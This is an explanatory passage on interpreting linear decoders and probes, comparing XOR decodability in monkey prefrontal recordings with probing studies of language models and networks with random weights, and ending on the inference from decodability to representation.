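Testing a decoder on conditions it was not trained on picks out far fewer variables than ordinary decoding does. In Bernardi and colleagues' recordings, it narrowed almost 35 candidate variables to two or three, each meaningful in the task. But the test measures the format of information, and a brain area can hold information in a convenient format that no other area uses.

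Suppose another neuron in the population responds to the brightness of the room by the same amount whatever the animal is looking at. A decoder for brightness trained on circles will then generalize almost perfectly to triangles. But if the neuron has no connection to the circuits that control the animal's response, its signal has no effect on behaviour. Many sensory features could behave like this, because a feature that enters the brain independently of the others may keep its own direction in population space without any learning.

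Conversely, the grouping that controls behaviour can have the lowest score on the generalization test. Suppose an animal has to press a lever when the XOR of shape and colour is true, and its neural activity has the distorted-square arrangement with g = 0.5. A downstream neuron that receives input only from the third neuron controls the lever, so the animal responds correctly on 89 percent of trials. Silencing the third neuron would reduce the animal's accuracy to chance. Yet the XOR scores 5 percent on the generalization test, while shape and colour each score 95 percent.

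Both cases also appear in real data, though less clearly. In Monkey 1, cue shape generalized best even though it did not determine the correct response. It did affect how fast the monkey responded, so the brain may not have ignored it. Context failed to generalize in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared, when the monkeys presumably needed it to choose an action. They could have used context in a form that differed from image to image, or read it from another area.

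An animal can make correct inferences without an abstract format. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a monkey could use a large lookup table of possible trial sequences to adjust to a new context without explicitly representing context.

### Conditions that are new to the animal

The monkeys in these experiments had practised all the conditions many times, including those left out of the decoder's training. Bernardi and colleagues assume that transfer in the decoder is a good guide to how an animal would handle situations that are new to the animal, as long as these are not too different from familiar ones. Neither their experiment nor Fascianelli and colleagues' tested this assumption.

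Bernardi and colleagues propose introducing a new cue for each context and showing it with only three of the four images. If the monkey has grouped the conditions by context, it should respond correctly the first time the cue appears with the fourth image. Fascianelli and colleagues propose teaching both of their monkeys a new set of stay and shift cues. They predict that Monkey 2, in which the rule generalized early, would learn the cues faster than Monkey 1. Courellis's doctoral dissertation (2025) describes a related project that attempts to predict the neural representation of new tasks that patients perform without practice.

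Changing the stimuli also makes the decoding test more demanding. With Wójcik and colleagues' second set of colours, a researcher can train a decoder on the old colours and test it on the new ones. Researchers who study language models can similarly train a linear probe on one kind of text and test it on another. If the decoder works on unfamiliar material, it is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one stimulus set, although the brain or language model may still not use the decoded information.

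An intervention could test both the format of the shape signal and whether the brain uses it. An experimenter could find the direction in population activity that separates circles from triangles among red stimuli, then push activity towards the triangle side while the animal views blue ones. If downstream areas read shape in the same way for both colours, the animal should report more triangles. If the push changes its reports for red stimuli but not for blue ones, the brain uses the signal in a form that depends on colour, even if a decoder trained on one colour works on the other.

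## Linear probes for arbitrary feature combinations in language models

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). A linear probe is a linear decoder trained on these activations instead of firing rates. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as heavily inspired by neuroscience and notes an advantage over it, which is that researchers can read every artificial neuron exactly. Probing therefore avoids the problems caused by electrode drift and by pooling neurons from different sessions.

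### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind suggested that if probes can read two features of a text (properties such as whether it contains "not") from a language model, another probe can often read their XOR, even when the model has no obvious reason to compute it. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thought this was implausible and set out to refute it in January 2024, but his results supported Shah.

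Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B simple statements about where cities are, half of which contained "not". He put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, using the same speaker for each statement and its negation. This gave eight conditions, one for each combination of speaker, negation and truth.

Marks trained the probes on activations from layer 14 at the full stop that ended each statement. Researchers often use the final token because, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) explains, that position can draw on all the earlier ones. He trained on 80 percent of the statements and tested on the rest.

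A probe could classify the XOR of speaker and negation with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. This XOR groups Alice's statements without "not" with Bob's statements that contain it, and that grouping has no evident use in predicting text. Marks got similar results when he moved the name to the end. He also got similar results when he used random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and trained a probe on the XOR of the last two words.

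Some XORs in these data have a meaning. A statement with "not" is true when the city is not in the named country, so the XOR of truth and negation is whether the city is in that country. This would be useful for a model with geographic knowledge to compute. The XORs that involve the speaker or the word "banana" are more surprising.

### What a probe can score without an XOR direction

If activations were just the sum of a speaker term and a negation term, a probe could still score 75 percent on the XOR of the two features. It would output "yes" whenever the speaker was Alice or the statement contained "not", and would be wrong only when both were true. Nearly perfect accuracy is well above 75 percent, so the activations must contain an interaction between the two features.

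In a second test, Marks subtracted the average activations of the statements with "not" from the activations of each of those statements, and did the same separately for the statements without it. A linear probe could then no longer detect negation. If the contributions of speaker and negation just added up, only the speaker's would remain. The speaker alone gives no information about the XOR, so a probe would score 50 percent, a lower baseline than in the first test. Probes could still decode the XOR accurately. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues equalized the average activity of prefrontal neurons for a similar purpose.

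However, the XOR signal was weaker than the signals for the individual features. Marks examined the principal components, which are the directions in activation space ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Negation appeared along the first component and the speaker along the third, but the XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. Probe accuracy does not show this difference. More generally, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) argues that comparing two probes' scores cannot establish which feature contributes more to the activations.

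Marks also shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices. This erases what the model learned in training but preserves many statistical properties of the weights.

| Feature | Trained model | Model with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Readable | Readable |
| Negation | Readable | Readable |
| XOR of speaker and negation | Perfect or nearly perfect | No better than the 75% baseline |
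| Truth of the statement | Readable | Not readable |

Probes could still read the speaker and negation because a given word still produced the same input every time. They could not read the XOR, which suggests that reading it depends on something the model learns, whereas the theory of mixed selectivity shows that random connections can be enough to make an XOR readable.

### Few statements and many dimensions

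Marks had 3,000 statements, so he trained each probe on about 2,400 examples with 5,120 activations each. A probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels on its training data, as Cover's count implies. Readers also noticed that some probes scored below 50 percent on the shuffled model, although a probe that has learned nothing should score about 50 percent.

Marks attributed the low scores to how he had split a small, balanced dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India, and five are true. If four true ones and one false one fall into the training set, the probe may learn that statements about India are true, but four of the five in the test set are false. He later repeated the probing with 10,000 inputs of random text to check that scores far below 50 percent would not occur with more data.

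Overfitting does not explain the probe's success on the trained model, because it lowers accuracy on held-out statements. Each statement also has the same speaker as its negation but the opposite truth value, and therefore the opposite XOR label, so a probe that had memorized cities would tend to get the XOR wrong. The result for the shuffled model is less certain, because that model could contain a weak XOR signal that 2,400 examples were too few to detect.

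Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. One reader used 100,000 Amazon reviews and a different, unnamed model to test whether probes could read the XOR of the speaker and the review's sentiment. Probes scored above 90 percent on each feature, but their accuracy on the XOR varied by layer and never exceeded 75 percent. A probe could reach about 75 percent even if the model had no XOR direction. That baseline would be slightly lower if the probe sometimes misread the sentiment, so a weak XOR signal is possible. The reader said he had low confidence in the result. Another reader reported that in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, accuracy exceeded 75 percent only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

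The evidence is therefore good for LLaMA-2-13B on short, uniform texts, but it does not establish that linear probes can read the XOR of any two features in language models generally. Marks also tested his probes on new statements from the same eight conditions as in training, which is the easier of the two tests described in the previous section.

### Should a probe fail when a constant feature changes?

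Marks had doubted Shah's claim because it seemed to imply that probes should almost never work on new kinds of text. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read a feature a, such as positive sentiment, on texts where another feature b is always false. In these texts, a and the XOR of a and b always agree, so the probe can use the direction for either one. If both directions are equally strong, the arrangement is the tetrahedron from the previous section, and accuracy falls to 50 percent on texts where b is true.

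A model represents many features, and almost any change of material, such as from film reviews to product reviews, alters at least one feature that was constant in the probe's training data. In practice, probes often still work on new material, but they become less accurate the less it resembles the training data.

The main reply is that XOR directions carry less variance than single-feature directions. The arrangement is then closer to the distorted square, where one weak XOR does little harm.

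Many weak XORs could still cause trouble together. Suppose m features are constant in training, and the XOR of each one with a has its own direction, with strength g relative to a. If k of these features change in the new texts, the probe's signal is proportional to

1 + (m − k)g² − kg²

With 200 such features and g = 0.1, the signal is 3 on the training material, 2 after 50 features have changed, 1 after 100 and 0 after 150. This calculation assumes that the directions are perpendicular and equally noisy, but it shows how weak XORs could produce the gradual loss of accuracy that researchers observe.

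In Marks's own tests, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, but one trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it. The weaker transfer could happen without a useless XOR. In statements without "not", truth is the same as whether the city and country match, so the probe could have learned to detect a match, which would make it wrong on negated statements.

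Shah saw this as a familiar problem in which two features occur together in the training data and the probe picks up the wrong one. Marks agreed but thought the usual remedy would be much harder to apply, because a researcher can vary a few suspicious features in the training data but not every feature the model represents.

### Where the XOR signal could come from

One possible source of the XOR signal is interference between features. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each head has a fixed total weight to distribute among those tokens. If the same head carries both the speaker's name and "not", then "not" may slightly weaken the information about the speaker. Suppose "Alice" normally adds a vector u to the activations but adds u + δ when "not" is also present. The extra vector δ then appears only for the combination, and a probe can use it to read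 the XOR. If this explanation is right, the XOR signal should be weak, as Marks found. One could test the explanation by disabling the heads that matter most for one feature and checking whether the XOR remains readable.

A quick simulation by Fabien Roger supports a version of this idea. He passed artificial inputs through ten layers of random connections. A probe could read the XOR of two features only if the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained language models often store information redundantly, so training may create the copies that Marks's shuffled model lacked.

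The second explanation is that a probe adds up signals from many other features. Marks favoured this explanation but was not satisfied with it. For example, a feature that detects the combination of the first name "Michael" and the surname "Jordan" would be useful to a model. Let a and b be 1 when the first name and surname, respectively, are present and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 only when both are present. A linear probe can then compute the XOR of the two names as a + b − 2f. No such feature is likely to exist for "Alice" and "not", but many useful features might each correlate slightly with that combination, beyond their correlation with either word alone. Marks found it odd that such weak correlations would add up to nearly perfect accuracy.

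Shah proposed that the XORs may also be useful. If the activations contain separate directions for a, b and their XOR, the next layer can read any yes-or-no function of a and b linearly. Negation is a plausible case of a useful XOR, since "not" reverses the truth of a statement. For an unrelated pair such as "true" and "banana", the model would have to compute the XOR before it was clear whether it would help. Another participant in the discussion compared computing XORs in advance to reservoir computing, and expected the useless ones to fade in models trained to be sparse.

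*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how a useful computation can make XORs readable as a by-product. Newgas trained a small network on 100 on-off inputs, with three on at a time, to output whether both inputs in each pair were on. There are 4,950 pairs, but the standard network had only 1,000 neurons in its middle layer.

Each neuron ended up with one of two weights for every input, one positive and one negative, in no obvious pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to the signs of their two weights. The table gives each group's approximate responses when no other inputs are on.

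| Weights on the two inputs | Neither on | First on | Second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: both positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Q: first positive, second negative | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| R: first negative, second positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| S: both negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(P − Q − R + S) is 1 only when both inputs are on, which is what Newgas trained the network to report. But another combination of the same neurons, (20/3)(Q + R − 2S), gives the XOR. A version with random, untrained weights in the first layer gave a similar pattern, as the theory of random mixing predicts.

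Newgas also uses the example to explain why probes often generalize. Reading the XOR requires larger weights than reading one input. For the responses in the table, the weight vector is about 2.4 times as long. Researchers usually penalize large weights when they train a probe, and this penalty favours reading the single feature if it and the XOR both fit the training data.

In the example, unlike in a language model, the inputs are nearly independent and each arrives on its own channel. Other active inputs also add noise to the readout. According to Newgas's approximate analysis, its variance grows with the square of the number of active inputs and is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. With ten or more inputs active, the network began to shift toward cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs instead of detecting their combination.

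### Superposition and mixed selectivity

Prefrontal cortex and language models both contain units that respond nonlinearly to combinations of inputs, which can make arbitrary groupings decodable. Language models are also thought to use superposition, storing more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as a linear overlay, in which the activations for a combined concept are approximately the sum of those for its parts. In an image network, adding the activations for an elephant to those for a pink ball gave roughly the activations for a picture of both.

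In a network that represents features in superposition, a neuron responds to many features, but its mixed selectivity is linear. Superposition alone therefore cannot let a linear probe read the XOR of two features. However, the network's activations are only approximately a sum of feature vectors, and the remainder may contain the interactions that the probe needs.

Unlike the mixing in prefrontal cortex, superposition compresses a very large number of features into fewer dimensions, which works only because most features are absent from any given text. In the study of 24 conditions, prefrontal neurons spread three variables over many dimensions, and every variable had a value on every trial.

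Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, calculate how far this compression can go. They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one:

- Features are linearly represented if the activations are a sum Σ zᵢaᵢ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is the direction that stores it.
- Features are linearly accessible if each one has a probe bᵢ whose weighted sum of the activations gives zᵢ with an error below some small ε.

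The second claim does not follow from the first. If at most k of m features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough for a nonlinear method to recover every feature's value. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons, and that k² log m is enough, up to constants that depend on ε. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the neurons needed for nonlinear recovery and quadruples those needed for linear probes. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

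The k² comes from interference. A probe for one feature also responds slightly to every other active feature, by an amount that depends on the overlap between bᵢ and aⱼ. To keep the total error below ε with k features active, each overlap has to be smaller than about ε/k. Random directions overlap this little if the number of neurons is proportional to (log m)/(ε/k)², which is k² log m/ε². The lower bound shows that no other arrangement can use far fewer neurons, and Garg and colleagues show that this bound also holds when features are either on or off and a probe only has to classify them.

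Their framework helps to distinguish two ways of making XORs readable. Suppose a model has 1,000 on-off features, of which ten are active in a given text. Of the 499,500 pairs of features, 9,900 have exactly one active feature, which makes their XOR true, and only 45 have both active. A model that stored every XOR along its own direction would lose the sparsity that superposition depends on. If the model instead stored a feature f that is on only when features a and b are both active, and did the same for other pairs, far fewer of these added features would be active at once. A probe could still compute the XOR as a + b − 2f. This favours explanations in which the model detects useful combinations and the probe computes the XOR from them.

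Even with the more efficient method, storing all the pairs would raise the number of active features from 10 to 55, and the k² log m formula would require more than fifty times as many neurons. But that formula guarantees accuracy for every possible text, and Marks's probes had to work only on a narrow set of statements.

Marks had also worried about XORs of three or more features. If the XOR of two features counts as a feature that can enter further XORs, N features produce about 2ᴺ combinations. Forster's theorem implies that linear probes need at least about 2^(N/2) dimensions to read all of these combinations perfectly for every setting of the N features. The 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B would be enough for at most 24 features. Shah expected XORs to become weaker as they involved more features, which is consistent with this limit.

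To know what a model represents, researchers therefore need to separate basic features from combinations of them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes a method based on short descriptions. It treats a set of features as a dictionary and compares dictionaries by their size and by how many entries it takes to describe an input. If the basic features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any other dictionary that balances the two efficiently must use at least twice as many entries as the dictionary of basic features for some inputs.

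Like a decoder's weights in brain recordings, a probe's weights don't reliably show where information is stored. Garg and colleagues show that the direction that stores a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost perpendicular. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction may therefore hardly change the feature. The two directions cannot be almost perpendicular if the vectors that store and read features all have lengths close to 1 and the probes are accurate.

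### Tests on later models

No one seems to have published a direct repetition of Marks's experiment on a recent model. However, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied the methods of the monkey studies to Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, two model families from 2024. They converted the task with hidden contexts to text, replacing the images with four invented words and using "left" or "right" as the answers.

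Zeng and Wang combined context, response and outcome into eight conditions and tested all 35 balanced dichotomies. They counted a session as showing inference if the model, like the monkeys, answered above chance on the first new word after its first error in a new context. In the sessions with inference, context had the abstract arrangement that earlier work had found in the human hippocampus. This arrangement appeared mainly in the model's middle and higher layers, while lower layers already carried the word's identity.

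The results show that ordinary decoding and generalization to left-out conditions can be studied in the same way in a language model and a brain. The experiment does not test whether useless XORs are readable, because context matters for the answer and the word itself determines which pair it belongs to, which is the XOR of context and correct response.

Zeng and Wang could also change the model, which is difficult to do as precisely in an animal. When they trained the higher layers towards a more abstract arrangement, sessions with inference became 2.7 times as common. This is stronger evidence than decoding alone that the arrangement matters, although the training could also have changed other properties of those layers.

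## Probing networks whose task is known, and probing for random labels

A language model learns to predict text of every kind, so it is hard to tell whether a given feature, such as the combination of "Alice" with "not", is useless to it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a smaller network on a task in which some variable cannot help, then testing whether a probe can decode that variable. They can also probe the same network before training, or train a probe on random labels.

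### A variable that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help these networks choose an answer. They trained the comparison networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. The team then trained a probe to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones, and repeated the experiment with singular and plural subjects and objects.

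The probes did almost equally well on both sets of networks. For one common design, accuracy on tense was 80.4 percent after training on mixed tenses and 78.4 percent after training on the past tense only, with chance at 50 percent. Across four designs and three properties, the largest gap was 2.6 percentage points. The probe was a small nonlinear network, which is more flexible than a linear decoder, but it could not succeed just by memorizing which verbs are in the past tense, because the test sentences used different verbs from the training sentences.

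Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with, which are lists of numbers derived from how words occur in a large body of text. When the team used random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense in the simplest design fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent. Even then, whether tense had varied during training made almost no difference to accuracy.

The close match between the two sets of networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ordinary task may hardly require tense either. Training also does not push a network to discard a variable that never changes. Ravichander and colleagues' second experiment avoids this weakness. They trained networks to report whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at a random later position in half the strings. Like stimulus width in Wójcik and colleagues' experiment,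 the "c" varied from trial to trial but never affected the correct answer.

A probe could detect the "c" well above chance. It was less accurate in networks with fewer units, although these did the task just as well, which suggests that irrelevant information survives more easily in networks with spare capacity. A larger probe was not reliably more accurate.

### Before and after training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed image networks before and after training to find out what training adds or removes. Each image showed a shape with a colour and a texture, and the three features varied independently. They trained two standard designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to report one of the features, then used linear decoders to read all three from the upper layers.

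All three features were decodable before any training. A decoder could identify colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, which still responds to local patches of the image. In a second set of images, small copies of one letter formed the outline of a larger letter. Decoders could identify either letter with more than 60 percent accuracy from the same AlexNet layer, and with about 25 percent accuracy from an untrained ResNet-50. Chance was 4.3 percent.

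Training made the feature the network had to report easier to decode, unless accuracy was already at its maximum. The other features became harder to decode but stayed above chance, much as width did in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. In AlexNet, decoding accuracy for these other features also fell from layer to layer, so an experimenter who probed only the last layers would underestimate how much irrelevant information the network carried.

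Training can make a feature harder to decode even if that feature would give the right answer. When shape and colour always occurred together, the networks favoured colour, and in some layers of AlexNet shape became harder to decode than before training. The more easily a feature could be decoded from untrained networks, the more the trained networks favoured it.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that decoders often could not read a feature that helped to predict the correct answer. They gave a five-layer network 32 binary inputs. Half carried an easy feature, which a linear decoder could read directly from the inputs, and half carried a hard feature, which required an XOR-like computation. The hard feature matched the correct answer 90 percent of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did.

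Decoders could read the easy feature fairly well even when it did not help to predict the answer, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network relied on it. Nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones. The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one, even when the easy feature predicted the answer correctly only 80 percent of the time.

The theory that random mixing makes XORs readable depends on the number of conditions, so this result doesn't contradict it. Sixteen on-off inputs can form 65,536 patterns, and the decoders had only 64 units. By Cover's count, a linear decoder reading so few units can produce only a tiny share of the possible groupings of those patterns. The prefrontal study had only 24 conditions and more than enough neurons. In these image and on-off experiments, simple features stayed decodable even when the task didn't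 require them, but a complex feature was decodable only if the network had learned to compute it.

### Features that a network uses equally but represents unequally

If training favours the features a task needs, the most important features might produce the largest differences in activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute several features, each with its own output. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one on-off input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The trained network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

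The team measured each feature's strength in the last layer before the outputs. They predicted the activations from the feature's value and calculated

R² = 1 − (variance left unexplained) / (total variance)

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. Yet the network used both in the same way, by applying a linear readout to this layer. Pushing the activations along either feature's direction reversed the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller push.

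Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. A decoder could read the easy feature from the untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy, and the network learned to report that feature almost immediately. When the team trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute the XOR of x and y by finding cases where at least one is true and excluding those where both are, or by detecting "x without y" and "y without x" separately and combining them. These methods produce different activation patterns, which a measure based only on the final XOR partly misses. The gap disappeared when the team trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern that reflected the hard feature's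 inputs.

Features present in 10 percent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. In transformers, the type of network behind most language models, features that came earlier in the output tended to explain more variance. But the bias towards easy features has exceptions. ResNets favoured shape over colour in one experiment, although they learned colour faster, and some networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature.

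These results change how one should interpret the weak XOR signal in Marks's language model. A useless by-product would probably have a weak signal, but a nonlinear feature that the model needs might have one too, so signal strength is a poor guide to whether a network uses a feature.

The bias also affects comparisons between systems. On a common measure of similarity, a network that computes both features looks much like one that computes only the easy feature. Lampinen and colleagues ask whether brains have similar biases. If they do, neuroscientists may be finding mainly the simpler computations. Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Activity in such a system shows little resemblance to the quantities in the calculation, so a researcher could miss a variable the system uses.

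### Random labels as a control

Even when a probe reads a variable accurately, it may have learned much of the task itself during training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes learn this way by training them on meaningless labels. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word as a list of activations that depends on the rest of the sentence. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as "singular noun".

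For the control task, they drew a random tag for every distinct word and gave all its occurrences the same tag. This resembles tossing a coin once for each experimental condition, as described earlier, with words in place of conditions. Held-out sentences contain mostly familiar words, so a probe that has memorized the tags will succeed on them too. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

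This "selectivity" is unrelated to a neuron's selectivity, so "probe selectivity" is a less confusing name. The table gives the results in percent, with probe selectivity in percentage points. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Source of the activations | Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers over ELMo's word embeddings | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
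| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers over ELMo's word embeddings | Nonlinear | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Nonlinear | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On the first layer, the nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one at tagging parts of speech, but more than 20 points better at learning random tags. Its small advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater flexibility. The linear probe also learned most of the random tags, so making a probe linear does not prevent it from memorizing.

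Reducing the nonlinear probe's hidden layer to ten units cut its accuracy on random tags to 80.6 percent and left its accuracy on parts of speech at 97.2 percent. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not consistently help. On a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the nonlinear probe scored slightly better on the control task than on the real one.

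Probe selectivity can also reveal differences between trained and untrained layers that accuracy alone might miss. Probes predicted parts of speech about as well from ELMo's second layer as from untrained layers with random weights, but linear probes on the untrained layers were much better at learning random tags. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probes on the untrained layers relied more on recognizing individual words, while those on the second layer used something ELMo had learned from context.

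### Objections to control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed the control task so that only the probe could learn it, since nothing in a language model's training would lead it to store random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this assumption by running a control task on a model with random weights. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially, so it depends on the activations as well as the probe.

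*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. A word such as "run" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is a lookup table. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. It argues that this measure, unlike accuracy, does not require tuning the probe with control tasks.

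Researchers still use the original method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied it to parts of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high probe selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

The recordings from prefrontal cortex show why low probe selectivity doesn't mean that a variable is unimportant. A decoder could read every labelling of the 24 conditions, so it would do about as well on random labels as on the real ones. Probe selectivity would then be close to zero even for whether a trial tested recall or recognition, which the monkeys needed to know to respond correctly.

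High probe selectivity does not show that the system uses a variable either. It shows only that a grouping is easier to read than arbitrary ones. Suppose a population responds only to the width of a stimulus, in an experiment with eight equally frequent conditions and no noise. A decoder reads width with 100 percent accuracy but averages only about 63 percent on random divisions of the conditions into two equal groups. Probe selectivity is then about 37 points, even if the animal never uses width.

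### Networks with random weights

Recent studies have compared trained and untrained networks of other kinds, and used other methods. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed the activations of a drug-design network for 32,054 molecules. Linear probes on an untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network's score on every chemical property. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so it had learned something that these probes did not detect.

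Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain such results with the mathematics of random features. A sufficiently wide random network computes so many different functions of its input that some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth variable. The theory guarantees this only for very wide networks, so the team ran a simulation to find out how wide is enough. They generated two hidden variables, transformed them into 256 inputs with fixed random cosine functions, and passed these to a network. An untrained network needed only about 100 units for a linear probe to recover the hidden variables almost perfectly.

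The team distinguishes trained from untrained networks by reversing the prediction. Forward R² measures how well the activations predict the variables, and reverse R² measures how much of the variance in the activations the variables explain. With 1,024 units, the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.000 | 0.994 |

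The two scores resemble the sensitivity and specificity that Pohl and colleagues define for neural responses. A probe's accuracy corresponds to sensitivity, and the untrained network fails only on specificity. The team also tested probes outside the range of their training data. Narrow untrained networks did worse than trained ones, but wide untrained networks came close, so a probe can generalize well even when the network it reads from has not been trained.

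Six pretrained vision networks fell between the two extremes. Their activations had more structure than a random network's, but the variables the team probed did not dominate them. A network can still depend on a variable that has a low reverse R². The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment explained only about 5 percent of the variance, but the network relied on it completely.

Methods that need no labels have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations with a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often have a language model write a description of each feature, then test whether the description predicts where the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to Pythia language models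 with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights.

In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially with larger models. Scores fell close to chance only in a separate test, when the team gave the trained model a new random input each time a token occurred. A random network therefore seems to need only consistent inputs to produce features that are easy to describe. This is also why probes could read individual words from Marks's model with shuffled weights.

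In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues show that a good average score for the descriptions is not enough to establish that a model has learned the features, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing useful in trained models.

### What does not carry over to brains

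Researchers can inspect an artificial network before it has learned anything, but they have no such baseline for an animal. Evolution, development and experience have already shaped a monkey's brain before its first day on a new task. If a decoder can read stimulus width on that day, the explanation might be random wiring or a lifetime of looking at objects. Width may also be useful to the animal outside the task, whereas the networks trained from scratch on artificial inputs had no other task.

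A failure to decode a feature is harder to interpret in a brain than in an artificial network, because recordings are noisy and include only some of the neurons. Researchers can read every unit of an artificial network without error, so they can decode a feature perfectly even if it explains only 5 percent of the variance. They could easily miss such a feature in a recording of a few hundred noisy neurons. They could therefore fail to detect a hard, nonlinear variable that an animal relies on, yet decode an easy one that it ignores.

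Brains and artificial networks may also differ in how often irrelevant features survive training. Ravichander and colleagues trained their networks without penalizing the activity used to keep track of the letter "c", whereas neurons consume energy when they fire. In Wójcik and colleagues' simulations, activity had to be heavily penalized before networks converged on a code for the XOR alone. To predict from artificial networks how much irrelevant information a brain area retains, an experimenter would need to know how strongly the area limits its firing and how long the animal has practised.

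## What a successful decoder says about representation

Researchers who study a brain area cannot check a decoder's result against a known training task, and they often infer what the area represents from the decoder's success alone. Written out as an argument, the inference is:

1. A linear decoder can read a variable from the activity of an area.
2. A downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum.
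3. The area therefore represents the variable.

The second premise is about what a neuron could do, but on most definitions the conclusion is about what the brain does. Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the assumptions that researchers use to get from one to the other in the decoder's dictum. Two of them are hard to dispute. If activity differs between conditions, it carries information about them, and if a population code represents a condition, some method must be able to decode it. Researchers then add a theory of content on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it, as long as the information is in a format suited to that role. Finally, they assume that a linear classifier is similar enough to the brain's own way of reading its signals to stand in for it.

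The assumption about population codes implies that represented variables are decodable, but this does not support the dictum, which requires that most unrepresented variables not be decodable. Ritchie and colleagues doubt that this requirement is met, because they consider linear classifiers "informationally greedy". They cite work in psychology in which linear models of decisions did surprisingly well even with more or less arbitrary weights. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard also dispute the inference from decoding to representation, on four conceptual grounds.

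### How much a success should change a researcher's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a successful decoder should count. Let U mean that the brain uses the variable and D that a decoder can read it. Then

P(U | D) / P(not U | D) = [P(U) / P(not U)] × [P(D | U) / P(D | not U)]

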